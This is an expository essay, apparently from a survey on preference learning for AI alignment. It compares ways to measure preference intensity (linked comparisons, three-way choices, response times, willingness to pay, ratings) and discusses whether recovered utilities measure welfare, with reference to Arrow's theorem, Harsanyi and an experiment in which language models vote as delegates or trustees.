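An anonymous comparison doesn't record who made the choice or how much they cared. Linking several answers from the same person shows which choices belong together and separates lasting differences between people from random error. To measure how much people cared, an organiser can time each choice, ask what the preferred option is worth in money, or ask for a rating. Linked answers are usually cheaper to collect, but they still record only choices, so estimating average utility from them requires stronger assumptions.

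### Two answers from the same person

Suppose half of a chatbot's users prefer one response by 2 units, the other half prefer the alternative by 1 unit, and β = 1. The first response is better by 0.5 units on average. It wins 57.5% of comparisons, but a Bradley–Terry fit to that win rate estimates a lead of only 0.30 units because it assumes that all users have the same utilities.

Asking each user twice shows that users differ. If every user had a 57.5% chance of picking the first response each time, 33% would pick it twice. In this population 42% do, because the first response's supporters pick it almost every time. The excess of about 9 percentage points is the variance of the choice probabilities across users. Shirali and colleagues divide it by the squared slope of the link function to estimate V, the variance of the utility gaps, which cannot be estimated from anonymous answers. They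 then put V into the earlier approximation of the win rate, F(d̄) + ½F″(d̄)V, and solve for the average gap d̄. In this example they get 0.51, and the true value is 0.5.

The two answers can concern different pairs of responses. The researchers train a model on pairs of comparisons by the same annotator to predict how likely one person is to give any two particular answers. They then apply it to the case where one person makes the same comparison twice. The dataset therefore needs only a tag that links two records, not the annotator's name, group or other answers.

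They tested the correction in an artificial setting where prompts and responses are numbers from 1 to 40 arranged in a circle. Three equally common types of user want a response equal to the prompt, ten above it or ten below it, and the rewards make average utility highest near the two outer positions. Ordinary DPO favoured the middle position, whereas the corrected version favoured the outer ones. The corrected version came closer to the best policy when they made the correction stronger than their theory recommends.

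The correction is approximate, and it fails when some people care far more than others. In the college-aid example with β = 1, the true average for the grant information is +1.2. The uncorrected estimate is −0.34, and the nearest solution of the corrected equation is −0.55, which is further from the true average. The approximation is based on the logistic curve's shape near the average, so it is useless for a gap of ten units, which lies on the flat part of the curve.

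More repeated comparisons from each person would help. Aiyer and Shao (2026) prove in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* that the number needed per person grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest difference in average utility to be detected. But Chatbot Arena's data from January 2024 averaged fewer than three votes per user.

### An answer from every type of user

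Shirali and colleagues also consider much richer data, in which one member of each user type compares every pair of responses. If the types are equally common and choose with Bradley–Terry noise at β = 1, the average gap then has an exact formula. A person with gap d picks the first response at odds of eᵈ to 1. Multiplying the odds for all k members of a panel gives

Pr(all pick the first) / Pr(all pick the second) = exp(d₁ + d₂ + … + d_k),

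so the logarithm of this ratio, divided by k, is the average gap. With gaps of 2 and −1, both members pick the first response in 23.7% of panels and the second in 8.7%. The ratio is 2.72, its logarithm is 1, and half of that is 0.5.

The formula works even in the college-aid example, with panels of four high-income students and one low-income student. All five pick the grant information in about 0.5% of panels, when the four high-income students all err. All five reject it far less often, because the low-income student almost never errs. The ratio of these two frequencies is about 403 to 1, its natural logarithm is 6, and a fifth of that is 1.2. But only one panel in 190 is unanimous, and none would be if people never made errors.

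A developer can build this formula into a version of DPO that trains only on unanimous panels. Shirali and colleagues call such a loss consistent, meaning that with enough data it leads to the policy with the highest average utility, minus the usual penalty for drifting from the original model. They also prove that with more than three types and Bradley–Terry noise, every consistent loss of this kind must discard all the panels that disagree. The theorem covers losses that depend on the prompt and responses only through the probabilities that the trained and original models give them.

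A developer can get around the theorem by fitting one reward model to each type of annotator, averaging the models' scores, and running DPO on data relabeled with those averages instead of on the original comparisons. This uses every answer, but it requires training and storing several models and knowing each annotator's type, perhaps from a questionnaire.

In the experiment with simulated users who liked long, short or medium-length texts, the unanimous-panel loss raised DPO's agreement with average utility from 67.4% to 71.7% of test pairs. The researchers got the labels by repeatedly drawing simulated answers for each pair until all three types agreed. This was an easy test, because real annotators with settled views might never agree.

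### What one answer per person hides about the mix of users

Linked answers can also reveal which preferences go together. Suppose responses differ in warmth and detail, and each person's utility is a weighted sum of the two. In one population, half the people want more of both and half want less of both. In another, half want more warmth and less detail, and half want the reverse. If all the weights have the same magnitude, every comparison splits evenly in both populations, so one answer per person cannot distinguish them, however many people answer.

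Two answers per person can distinguish the two populations. Someone who picks the warmer of two responses will tend to pick the more detailed of two others in the first population, but the less detailed one in the second. A response with an extra unit of both warmth and detail sharply divides the first population and leaves everyone in the second indifferent. Its average utility is zero in both cases, so a utilitarian has no reason to care which one holds, but an egalitarian would much prefer the second.

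Halpern and colleagues describe two results that generalize this to utilities that are weighted sums of features. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis assume Bradley–Terry noise, while Ge and colleagues, in a different 2026 paper from the one on distortion, assume choices without error. Both show that a single comparison per person cannot reveal which of two responses an egalitarian standard favours. Under mild structural conditions, two comparisons per person identify the full distribution of voter types. An analyst could then apply any standard of welfare to that distribution. One such standard is Nash welfare, which multiplies people's utilities together and so favours a response worth 2 to everyone over one worth 3 to half and 1 to the rest. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) cites Chidambaram and coauthors as a reason to collect three-way choices.

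When people choose without error, "type" means only the direction of a person's weights, because linked comparisons don't reveal their size. To get average utility, the analyst must assume that everyone's weights are equally large overall, which rules out groups that have more at stake. With Bradley–Terry noise, the analyst must instead make an assumption about β, as when one person answers many times.

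### Choosing the best of three

A three-way choice reveals two comparisons by the same person, because someone who picks a from a, b and c prefers it to both b and c. Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, prove how much this adds in a model where the utilities of all the options follow a joint normal distribution across people. Unlike distributional preference learning, the model allows utilities to be correlated. For example, people who like one film may also tend to like its sequel.

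The reason comparisons fail here is partly a matter of counting. Ten options have 45 win rates, but even after fixing the zero and the unit of utility, the model has 53 unknown means, variances and correlations. With three options there are three win rates and four unknowns. Adding the share of people who pick each option from all three is enough, because

Pr(a over b over c) = Pr(b over c) − Pr(b is the best of the three).

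This gives the frequency of all six possible rankings, which amounts to five independent numbers.

Suppose three answers, a, b and c, have the same average utility and the same spread. Every comparison between two of them splits evenly, however their utilities are correlated. If the utilities are independent, each answer is the favourite of a third of the people. But if a and b are near-copies, about half the people pick c, and a and b get about a quarter each.

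Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that best-of-three choices identify all the means and correlations for any number of options, up to the choice of zero and unit. Their guarantee for finite samples also requires every ranking of any three options to have probability at least γ, for some positive γ. The number of answers that suffices grows with the square of the number of options and with 1/γ²⁴, so halving γ multiplies it by about 17 million. This is an upper bound, and much less data may be enough in practice.

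If utilities are jointly normal, the theorem isn't needed to rank options by average utility, because the option with the higher mean always wins a majority in a pairwise comparison. Three-way choices also reveal the relative sizes of the differences between the averages and how the options' utilities are correlated. If the distribution is not normal, as with the two camps in the college-aid example, the estimates can still be wrong.

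Correlations are most useful for choosing a menu, where each person takes whichever option they like best. In survey data on sushi, fatty tuna was the best single item under every model. The best menu of two was fatty tuna and ordinary tuna under a model without correlations, but ordinary tuna and sea urchin under the model trained on three-way choices. The two kinds of tuna appeal to many of the same people, while sea urchin divides people and tends to appeal to those who care less for tuna.

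The gains in prediction were small. Each model received a person's ranking of four items and predicted which of two others the person would prefer. On sushi that everyone had ranked, the correlated model was right 68% of the time when it learned from three-way choices and 65% when it learned from comparisons, while the model without correlations was right 66% of the time. On films and jokes, three-way data improved the correlated model by one to five percentage points, mostly just enough to match the model without correlations.

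Some developers may already have such data. Halpern and colleagues note that annotators often rank several responses, and that developers then split the rankings into separate comparisons. Keeping each ranking whole would preserve the links between these comparisons without more annotation.

### Response times

People usually take longer to choose between options they value almost equally. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses response times to estimate average utility from anonymous data with only one choice per person.

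They rely on the drift-diffusion model, a standard account of quick decisions in psychology and neuroscience. A person starts undecided and accumulates noisy evidence about the two options. After time t, the balance of evidence is

W(t) = vt + B(t),

where v is the utility gap and B(t) is random noise (a Brownian motion). The person picks the first option when W reaches a threshold b, or the second when it reaches −b. A large gap makes W drift quickly toward one threshold, so the decision is fast and rarely wrong. A high threshold makes decisions slower and more accurate. Ignoring the times, the probability of picking the first option is 1/(1 + exp(−2bv)), which is the Bradley–Terry formula with β = 2b.

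Response times make it possible to separate b from v, since choices alone determine only their product. With b = ½, an indifferent student in the college-aid example would take 0.25 units of time on average to choose, a high-income student 0.23 and a low-income student 0.05.

Recall that pooled win rates would reveal the average gap if the link function were a straight line. Echenique and colleagues in effect construct a straight line by weighting each choice according to its speed. Let z be +1 for a choice of the first option and −1 for the second. They find the only smooth weight function w such that, for a person with any gap v,

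E[z × w(t)] = v.

Averaging z × w(t) over people therefore gives the average gap, no matter how the gaps vary. In the college-aid example, high-income students contribute −1 on average and low-income students +10, so the estimate converges to +1.2.

The exact weight is a ratio of two infinite series, but for fast answers it is close to b/t − 1/b. With b = ½, an answer that takes 0.025 units of time counts as 18 units of utility, one that takes 0.125 counts as about 2, one that takes 0.25 counts as 0.3, and one that takes 0.5 counts as less than 0.01. So the estimate depends heavily on the fastest answers, and an annotator who clicks without reading would appear to have a very strong preference.

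The method also has to estimate b from how rare extremely fast answers are. This works if everyone has the same threshold. If thresholds vary, the estimate converges to the lowest one, and the preferences of more cautious people then appear weaker than they are. For example, if the lowest threshold is ½, someone with a threshold of 1 who prefers an option by one unit would count as preferring it by only about 0.12 units. Echenique and colleagues acknowledge that this variation can cause error, though the error is small if all the thresholds are close together.

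Reading time is another difficulty, since people must take in two answers before they start to weigh them. If reading delays every choice by the same amount, a modified estimator can remove the delay. Without that change, the estimate of b grows without limit as data accumulate. The paper leaves person-to-person variation in the delay to future work. But people comparing two long chatbot answers probably spend most of their time reading, at speeds that differ a great deal.

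The test on real data used a much simpler task, in which each option had only two numbers, an amount of money and a delay. The existing dataset contained 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller reward today and a larger one between a day and a year later. The researchers used all of each person's choices to estimate how that person weighed money against delay, then averaged the results. They then tried to recover this average from anonymous samples of the choices. The ratio of the two estimated weights gives a direction. With 5,000 choices, the largest sample, that direction was about 3.6 degrees from the target when the estimate used response times and about 6.5 degrees with a standard Bradley–Terry fit. Both estimates were close to the target, so the improvement on this task was real but modest.

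If all the assumptions hold and utility is a weighted sum of known features, the distortion falls to 1, because with enough data the method finds an option with the highest average utility. Recording response times takes almost no extra effort and requires no identifiers. But Echenique and colleagues note that the standard preference datasets for language models do not yet include response times, so nobody has tested the method on the data it is meant to improve.

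### Willingness to pay

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) starts with a problem that arises even when only one person's preferences matter. A developer must choose between two language models. The first gives a better answer to a medical question and the second gives a better answer to a question about style, so each model wins one comparison. These results would be the same whether the developer cared mostly about medicine or mostly about style. Any method that uses only the comparisons must therefore pick the same model in both cases, and it will be wrong in one of them.

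This is the earlier impossibility argument with prompts in place of people. The hidden context is how much each prompt matters. Trade-offs between prompts do arise in training. When Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 test prompts through a run of DPO, the overall loss fell, but the loss on 27% of the prompts rose.

Their remedy is to ask annotators how much they would pay to replace one response with the other. They then fit scores by minimising the squared error between the score differences and the stated amounts. This fit estimates the mean, so if many people gave amounts in a shared unit, it would recover the average utility gap directly, with no link function to invert. In the college-aid example, amounts of −1 and +10 would have a weighted average of +1.2. The proof that the method selects the best model assumes that each extra dollar is worth the same to the person paying, and that the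 data cover all prompts and responses.

Five annotators gave more than 25,000 judgements on conversations from HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. They reported that stating an amount of money made each judgement take only 6% to 10% longer. Nobody paid the amounts stated, although the paper describes collecting real money as ideal.

In the most direct test, two models differed only in their responses to three prompts. Annotators compared those responses, stated amounts, and then said which model they preferred overall.

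| Test | DPO on comparisons | DPO on stated amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Picked the model the annotator preferred (401 cases) | 83.3% | 90.3% |
| Same, where the two methods disagreed (48 cases) | 33.3% | 91.7% |
| Favoured the preferred response on new pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Favoured the preferred response where only style differed | 66.7% | 55.6% |
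| Win rate against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The first two rows are good evidence that the amounts measure something comparisons miss, because the amounts predicted a separate judgement about the whole model. The other rows come from training language models on the full dataset. Training on amounts did not improve overall accuracy, but it made the models more accurate on the pairs people cared about and less accurate on style. However, these models did barely better than chance on new pairs.

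In a simulation that used another reward model's scores as the true utilities, training on the size of each utility difference produced 50% more average utility than the ordinary method, which trains on the sign alone. It also did better after 2,000 training steps than the ordinary method did after 14,000. But the simulated differences contained no error, so the gain from real data would probably be smaller.

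Whitfill and Slocum divide each annotator's amounts by that annotator's standard deviation, so that people who name large sums don't dominate. This also removes any real difference in how much people have at stake overall. That would be a problem for anyone averaging across users, though Whitfill and Slocum aim to serve the developer's preferences instead. Without the division, the results would depend on whether a dollar means the same to rich and poor users.

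### Ratings and a few cardinal questions

Ratings are the most familiar way to ask people how strong their preferences are. If people rated every option honestly and precisely on a shared scale, the option with the highest mean rating would have the highest average utility, and distortion would be 1.

Coarse scales lose some of this. On a five-point scale that divides utilities between 0 and 1 into equal steps, rounding changes each rating by at most half a step, so the top-rated option's average utility can be up to one step, or 0.25, below the best option's. If the best option averages 0.75, its average is at most 1.5 times the top-rated option's, but this ratio has no finite bound when the best option averages less than one step. The steps may also be unequal. Whitfill and Slocum avoid such scales because a rating of 5 does not mean five times as much as a rating of 1. Threshold labels,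 described earlier, have the same problem.

It matters more that voters rate on the same scale than that the scale has many levels. If each student in the college-aid example gave 1 to the response they preferred and 0 to the other, the grant information would average 0.2 and lose, as it does in a majority vote.

Rating every option takes effort, but a few well-chosen questions can reveal much of what full ratings would about average utility. Suppose a committee ranks 100 options, utilities can be any non-negative numbers, and members answer honestly in a shared unit.

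| Questions to each member, besides the ranking | Guaranteed distortion |
|---|---|
| None | no finite limit |
| Value of the first choice | 100 |
| Values of the top ten | 11 |
| Up to 50 questions that locate large drops in value | 3 |
| Values of all 100 options | 1 |

The second row can be proved briefly by selecting the option with the largest total value to the members who rank it first. That total is at least 1/100 of the sum of these totals over all options, and no option can be worth more than that sum, because nobody values anything above their first choice. For the top ten, the same argument also counts the values each member left unstated, none of which exceeds the average of that member's ten stated values.

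The organiser uses each member's ranking to choose the 50 questions. The organiser first learns what the member's first choice is worth, then finds how far down the list the member's utilities stay above half that value, then a quarter, and so on for seven halvings. Each search takes at most seven questions, because every answer halves the part of the list still in doubt. Rounding utilities down to these levels loses at most a factor of two, and ignoring everything below the last level adds at most one more.

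In a large electorate, an organiser could estimate each option's average utility from one rating per voter, without any rankings. With 10,000 voters and ten options, each voter could rate one randomly chosen option between 0 and 1. Each option would get about 1,000 ratings, so its mean rating would have a standard error of at most 0.016.

A random sample of voters' utilities can therefore estimate the average even when a full count of votes can't reveal it. In the college-aid example, asking 1,000 random students how much they would gain or lose would estimate the average of +1.2 with a standard error of 0.14. But samples often miss rare needs. If one user in 10,000 gained 20,000 units from a medical warning and everyone else lost one unit, the average would be about +1, but about 90% of samples of 1,000 users would include nobody who benefits.

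### Comparing the remedies

| Data | Extra cost | Privacy | Main assumptions | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two linked comparisons | Low | A tag linking two answers | Known link function; modest differences in stakes | Artificial example |
| One answer from every type | High | Each person's type | Known types; Bradley–Terry noise | Simulated users |
| Best-of-three choices | Low | No identifiers | Normally distributed utilities | Sushi, films and jokes; small gains |
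| Response times | Almost none | No identifiers | Same threshold for everyone; reading time known or constant | Choices between sooner and later rewards |
| Stated willingness to pay | 6–10% more time | No identity, but scaling uses each annotator's other answers | Honest amounts; money equally valuable to all | Five annotators; better choice of model, weak trained models |
| Ratings or a few cardinal questions | One question or many | Anonymous if each person answers once | Honest answers on a shared scale | Guarantees proved; little evidence on high stakes |

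Annotators can manipulate any of the intensity measures more easily once they know how the organiser will use them, by clicking faster, naming larger sums or giving extreme ratings. Linked comparisons offer less room for this, but they cannot detect high stakes without an assumption about noise. Repeated questions and the option to abstain, which Saravanan and colleagues study, help identify the kind of disagreement but do not measure its strength.

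A developer who already employs annotators could start by keeping full rankings, linking each person's answers and recording response times, then add a cardinal question for a random sample of comparisons. The answers to that question would also test the cheaper methods. If response times ranked the grant information lower but students' own ratings ranked it higher, the assumption of a shared threshold would be doubtful.

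Elections allow fewer of these measures. A ranked ballot already links all of one voter's comparisons, provided officials keep whole ballots and not just pairwise totals. But timing people in the voting booth or asking them to put a money value on their preferences would be hard to defend. Researchers could use a separate anonymous survey to ask how strong voters' preferences are, without changing how anyone's vote counts.

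## Whether recovered utilities would measure welfare

Even if a company knew every user's utility function, including the relative sizes of the gaps between options, it could not treat the average of those functions as average welfare. It would first have to put different people's utilities on a shared scale and show that what people prefer is good for them. Unlimited data on choices would not be enough to do either.

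### Arrow's theorem and the missing scale

In the college-aid example, dividing every low-income student's utilities by ten changes none of their choices, even between gambles, but lowers the average from +1.2 to −0.6. The two populations compared earlier, one with great need and one with slight need, could therefore be the same population described on two scales.

Arrow's theorem concerns rules that turn everyone's rankings of three or more options into one social ranking. Arrow required such a rule to handle any combination of rankings, to produce a complete and consistent order, to respect unanimous preferences, and to rank any two options using only people's preferences between those two. He proved that every rule with these properties has a dictator, a person whose strict preferences always prevail. The Borda count has no dictator, but it violates the last requirement.

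Amartya Sen restated the problem in 1970 with utility functions in place of rankings, to ask what extra information would help. Cardinal utilities alone do not help. When a rule ranks x and y, it may use only two numbers for each person. If each person's unit and zero are arbitrary, an analyst can rewrite a person's utilities of 3 and 1 as 300 and 2, or as any other pair in the same order, so the rule can use only the order. d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, also show that a common but movable zero makes no difference if each person's unit is still arbitrary. An analyst can add 1 to everyone's utilities, double Ann's, then subtract 1 from everyone's. This changes Ann's utility from u to 2u + 1 and leaves everyone else's unchanged, so the zero is no longer common.

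Some comparison between people is what removes the impossibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives examples of rules that become possible with each kind.

| What can be compared between people | A rule this permits |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Only rules with a dictator |
| Levels of welfare | Maximin |
| Gains and losses | The utilitarian sum |
| Whether each person is above or below a fixed zero | As few people as possible below zero |
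| Levels and gains, measured from a fixed zero | A prioritarian sum |

d'Aspremont and Gevers go further for gains and losses. If only these are comparable, and the rule treats people alike and favours any change that helps someone and hurts nobody, it must be utilitarian. Suppose one option gives two people utilities of 5 and 1, and another gives them 2 and 4. Since names don't matter, the second option is as good as 4 and 2. Levels are not comparable, so we can subtract 4 from the first person's utilities and 1 from the second's under both options. That leaves 1 and 0 against 0 and 1, which differ only in who gets what, so the options tie. The same steps show that any two options with equal totals tie, and therefore that a higher total always wins.

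The missing comparisons matter morally as well as mathematically. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem*, Peter is rich, Paul is poor, and a policy would move a little money from Peter to Paul. Paul favours the policy and Peter opposes it, and the same would be true if Paul were the rich one. Someone who judged only by their preferences would therefore have to give both transfers the same verdict. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, argue that adding information that allows such comparisons is the most promising escape from Arrow's result.

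### Harsanyi's argument for adding utilities

The economist John Harsanyi offered a different route to utilitarianism in the 1950s. He assumed that each person, and the planner who chooses for them, ranks gambles by expected utility, and that the planner never contradicts a unanimous preference or a unanimous indifference. The planner's utility function must then be a weighted sum,

U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x),

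apart from an added constant. If two gambles give every person the same expected utility, everyone is indifferent, so the planner must be too. The planner's utility therefore depends only on the individual utilities. It must also value an even gamble halfway between its two outcomes, as each individual utility does, and that makes the relationship linear.

The theorem allows unequal weights. To justify equal ones, Harsanyi imagined an impartial observer who is equally likely to be any member of society. In the college-aid example, showing the grant information gives this observer an 80% chance of losing 1 unit and a 20% chance of gaining 10, which is worth taking. But equal weights mean nothing until the units are fixed, because multiplying a person's utilities by ten and dividing their weight by ten leaves U unchanged. To fix them, the observer has to compare missing the grant as a poor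 student with reading an irrelevant paragraph as a rich one, and the students' choices do not provide that comparison.

Sen and the economist John Weymark also objected that utilities derived from gambles reflect attitudes to risk as well as amounts of welfare. Suppose a cautious person's choices maximise the expected square root of their welfare. Going from 0 to 1 unit of welfare then counts as much as going from 1 to 4. If everyone is cautious in this way, adding up their utilities gives extra weight to people who are badly off, so the total is prioritarian rather than utilitarian. Harsanyi's defenders can reply that no other measure of welfare has a better claim to be cardinal, but that is a philosophical argument, not a consequence of the theorem.

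### Normalization as a substitute

An analyst who cannot compare utilities between people may instead give everyone a scale of the same size. One method sets each person's favourite option at 1 and their least liked at 0. Another sets the least liked at 0 and makes each person's utilities add up to 1, as in much of the work on distortion. The two methods can select different winners, though both sound fair.

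Suppose a town is choosing between a library, a pool and an ice rink. Forty per cent of residents want only the library. The other 60% have no use for it and like the pool slightly better than the rink.

| | Library | Pool | Rink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library supporters (40%), own scale | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Other residents (60%), own scale | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| **Average, favourite set at 1** | 0.40 | **0.60** | 0.54 |
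| **Average, utilities add up to 1** | **0.40** | 0.32 | 0.28 |

The second method favours the library because the other residents have to divide their single unit between two options they like. If the rink were removed from the list, the pool would win under both methods. With only two options, both methods reproduce the win rate, so they would not help the college-aid company.

One can defend normalization as a way to give each person equal influence, which is a reasonable aim for an election. It measures welfare less well because it ignores differences in how much people have at stake. It also treats someone who has learned to expect little as fully satisfied once they get their favourite option, even if that option is modest. Grades have a similar problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if people may have very different thresholds for awarding a grade, a set of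 grades contains no more information than a set of rankings.

### What payments and response times assume

Stated payments don't solve the problem, even though everyone answers in dollars, because the amount a person would pay is their utility gap divided by what an extra dollar is worth to them. Suppose an extra dollar is worth 1 unit to a low-income student and 0.1 to a high-income student. Each low-income student would then pay $10 to see the grant information, and each high-income student would pay $10 to avoid it. The average payment to see it is 0.8 × (−$10) + 0.2 × $10 = −$6, although average utility is +1.2.

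Adding up payments gives more weight to the utility of people who need the money less. In this example, the result reverses if a dollar is worth more than 2.5 times as much to the low-income students as to the others. If the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to income, a common assumption in economics, that happens when the higher-income families earn more than 2.5 times as much as the low-income families. An analyst can correct for this by giving more weight to payments from poorer people, but choosing the weights requires judging how much an extra dollar matters to different people.

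Response times seem to avoid the need for money, but in the model used by Echenique and colleagues, they make utilities comparable between people only by assumption. The researchers present response times as an answer to Arrow's theorem, on the grounds that decision speed measures intensity. Their model measures each person's utility gap relative to the random noise in their decisions, and it gives everyone the same noise and the same decision threshold. If one person's gap, noise and threshold were all ten times another's, the two would make the same choices at the same speed. The researchers suggest estimating a separate threshold for each observed group, such as annotators who used the same interface. That would correct for groups that decide more cautiously, but not for differences between groups in how much utility a unit of noise represents.

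Comparisons between people are still possible. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of one person's slight inconvenience from wearing a mask and another's severe illness if the mask isn't worn. Almost anyone would say the illness matters more, but they would be judging by what illness does to people, not by a formula for converting utilities. The college-aid company could reason in the same way, because it knows what the grant pays for and roughly how much an irrelevant paragraph inconveniences a reader. The comparison is harder when two groups both want something intensely and nobody can identify a need.

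### When preference and welfare diverge

Let w(a, z) be how well a person in context z fares under option a, on whatever account of welfare one accepts. Let g(a, z) be everything else that contributes to the utility behind their choices. Then

ū(a) = E[w(a, z)] + E[g(a, z)].

Methods that correct for hidden context try to estimate expected utility. Differences in expected utility equal differences in average welfare only if the average of g is the same for every option. Even a perfect estimate of expected utility would not show whether this condition holds.

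**Mistakes and ignorance.** In an essay in *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982), edited by Sen and Bernard Williams, Harsanyi distinguishes manifest from true preferences. Manifest preferences are the ones people act on, including those that result from false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotion. True preferences are the ones people would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were calm. He counts only true preferences, and he also excludes those that come from sadism, envy or malice.

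Suppose half of the low-income students have never heard of the Pell Grant and would rather skip the information, giving it a utility of −1. Expected utility falls from +1.2 to +0.1, though the students need the money as much as before. Ignorance fits the hidden-context model well, because what a person knows is a context that a company can record or change. The company could explain the grant and ask again. More answers from uninformed students would not help, since their errors all go in the same direction.

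Unanimous preferences can also rest on mistaken beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two men who both prefer to fight a duel because each overestimates his chance of winning. If winning is worth 1, losing −5 and staying at home 0, and each man thinks he has a 90% chance of winning, each expects to gain 0.4. But one of them must lose, so their actual average is −2. An analyst cannot always detect such errors from behaviour. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that even favouring simpler explanations cannot rule out the hypothesis that people systematically choose what they least want.

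**Adaptation to deprivation.** Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum have argued that people come to want only what seems available to them. A student who long ago decided that college was out of reach may gain 1 unit, by their own standards, from information that would once have been worth 10. The student may understand the grant well, and gambles, payments and response times would all measure the gain as 1 unit.

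This gap only partly fits the model. The student's history is hidden context in the formal sense, and recording it would show that deprived students answer differently. But the record wouldn't determine whether the 1 or the 10 should count. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that a preference changed by adaptation, unlike one changed by learning, is no better informed than the one it replaced. Averaging over histories mixes the adapted preferences with the others.

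**Concern for others.** In his 1977 essay *Rational Fools*, Sen distinguished sympathy from commitment. People feel sympathy when others' suffering makes them miserable, so relieving that suffering improves their own welfare. Commitment leads people to choose something they expect to be worse for themselves because they think it right.

Suppose each high-income student loses 1 unit of welfare from the grant information but, out of commitment, adds a fifth of a low-income student's gain of 10 when choosing. Their utility is then −1 + 2 = +1, so everyone votes for the information. Expected utility is now 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = +2.8, but average welfare is still +1.2, because the low-income students' gain is counted in their own utilities and again in the high-income students' utilities. Malice would cause the opposite error. Knowing who a voter is does not reveal how much of their utility is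 concern for others, but asking them separately what would be best for them and what ought to happen might.

**Votes as expression.** The economist Geoffrey Brennan and the philosopher Loren Lomasky argued in *Democracy and Decision* (1993) that voting in a large election is more like cheering at a match than buying a product. Suppose a policy would leave a voter 1,000 units worse off, and the chance that one vote decides the result is one in ten million. Voting for the policy then carries an expected loss of 0.0001 units. If the voter gets even a hundredth of a unit of satisfaction from expressing loyalty to a party or an ideal, that satisfaction is 100 times the expected loss.

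Expressive voting violates a more basic assumption of the hidden-context model, that a ballot is a choice between two outcomes. An expressive voter chooses between two acts, and could sincerely vote for an outcome they would reject if the decision were theirs alone. This differs from strategic voting, which aims at the outcome. Paid annotators are in a similar position to expressive voters because they have no stake in the answers.

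**Votes for the public good.** Some voters choose what they think is best for everyone. Their votes are judgements that can be right or wrong, and the strength of their preferences matters less. By Condorcet's jury theorem, if 1,001 voters judge independently and each is right 55% of the time, the majority is right about 99.9% of the time. This accuracy is a good reason to trust the majority, but it doesn't come from adding up voters' utilities.

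Votes are harder to interpret when voters have different motives. Suppose 40% of voters support a policy because it benefits them, though they doubt that it is in the public interest. Another 20% support it at their own expense because they believe it is in the public interest. The policy wins 60% of the vote, although it benefits only 40% of voters and only 20% think it is in the public interest. The philosopher Jonathan Wolff called this the mixed-motivation problem. Recording each voter's motive would separate the two kinds of ballot, but the analyst would still have no common measure for adding them.

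### Preferences as evidence

Most defenders of preference data don't need to claim that getting what one prefers is the same as faring well. The philosopher Daniel Hausman argues that preferences are evidence of welfare when people are choosing for their own benefit, know the relevant facts and are good judges of them. On this view, how well a comparison indicates welfare depends on what is being compared. A user who asks a question and prefers the shorter of two answers is probably a good judge of which one serves them better. An annotator who compares two answers about a stranger's rare illness meets none of Hausman's conditions.

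The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel tried to keep welfare tied to choice while allowing for error. Their approach separates the options from conditions that should not matter, such as the order in which a screen lists them. Option x is better than y for a person who never chooses y when x is available, whatever those conditions are. By this standard, someone who always picks the detailed answer is better off with it, but the method does not rank the answers for someone who picks whichever comes first. An analyst may also discard choices when there is independent evidence that the person misunderstood the question.

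This method makes good use of hidden context because it treats variation across circumstances as a warning instead of averaging it away. But the more circumstances an analyst examines, the fewer verdicts remain. Someone also has to decide which conditions should not matter. The order of options on the screen clearly should not, but a bad mood might. The method also does not help with adapted preferences, which can be perfectly consistent across circumstances.

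A planner who departs in any way from what people say they want can be accused of paternalism. Harsanyi answered that a person's true preferences are still their own. That is fair in principle, but the planner has to estimate those preferences, and a planner with firm opinions will tend to find that well-informed people share those opinions. The accusation is much stronger when the planner overrides a choice than when the planner supplies a missing fact, because a student who is shown the grant information is still free to ignore it.

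Zhi-Xuan and colleagues draw a more radical conclusion from these gaps. They argue that people construct preferences from values and reasons, so AI developers should treat preferences as information about those values and not as the final target. A person may also be unable to compare some options. Someone torn between careers in music and law may remain torn after a small rise in the lawyer's salary. A single number for each career cannot represent this, because if the numbers were equal, the raise would make law preferable.

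They also observe that annotators in RLHF mostly judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful by a standard the developer has set, rather than report their own preferences. Averaging such judgements measures welfare only indirectly, and if most annotators fail to notice a demeaning stereotype, the model will learn to overlook it. The authors therefore want developers to align each system with norms that the people affected have negotiated and that suit its role, such as the norms of a good assistant. They expect agreement on norms to be easier than agreement on a scale for everyone's welfare. That seems plausible for traffic rules, but less so for abortion or immigration, where people dispute the norms themselves.

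### An experiment with delegates and trustees

Political theorists distinguish delegates, who vote as their constituents would, from trustees, who use their own judgement about their constituents' interests. In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested language models in both roles. GPT-4o wrote biographies of 100 imaginary Americans. Four models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, then voted on behalf of these people on contested policies and on five subjects where experts largely agree, such as vaccination and carbon emissions.

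As a delegate, the model predicted how the person would vote. As a trustee, it estimated the person's utility from a yes and from a no, on a scale from 0 to 100. One version asked for six successive five-year periods and added them up as

U = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + … + α⁵u₅,

where a higher α gives the future more weight. Suppose a yes is worth 40 in the first period and 60 in each later one, while a no is always worth 50. At α = 1 the trustee votes yes, by 340 to 300. At α = 0.3 it votes no, by about 71 to 66. Another version used one short-term and one long-term estimate.

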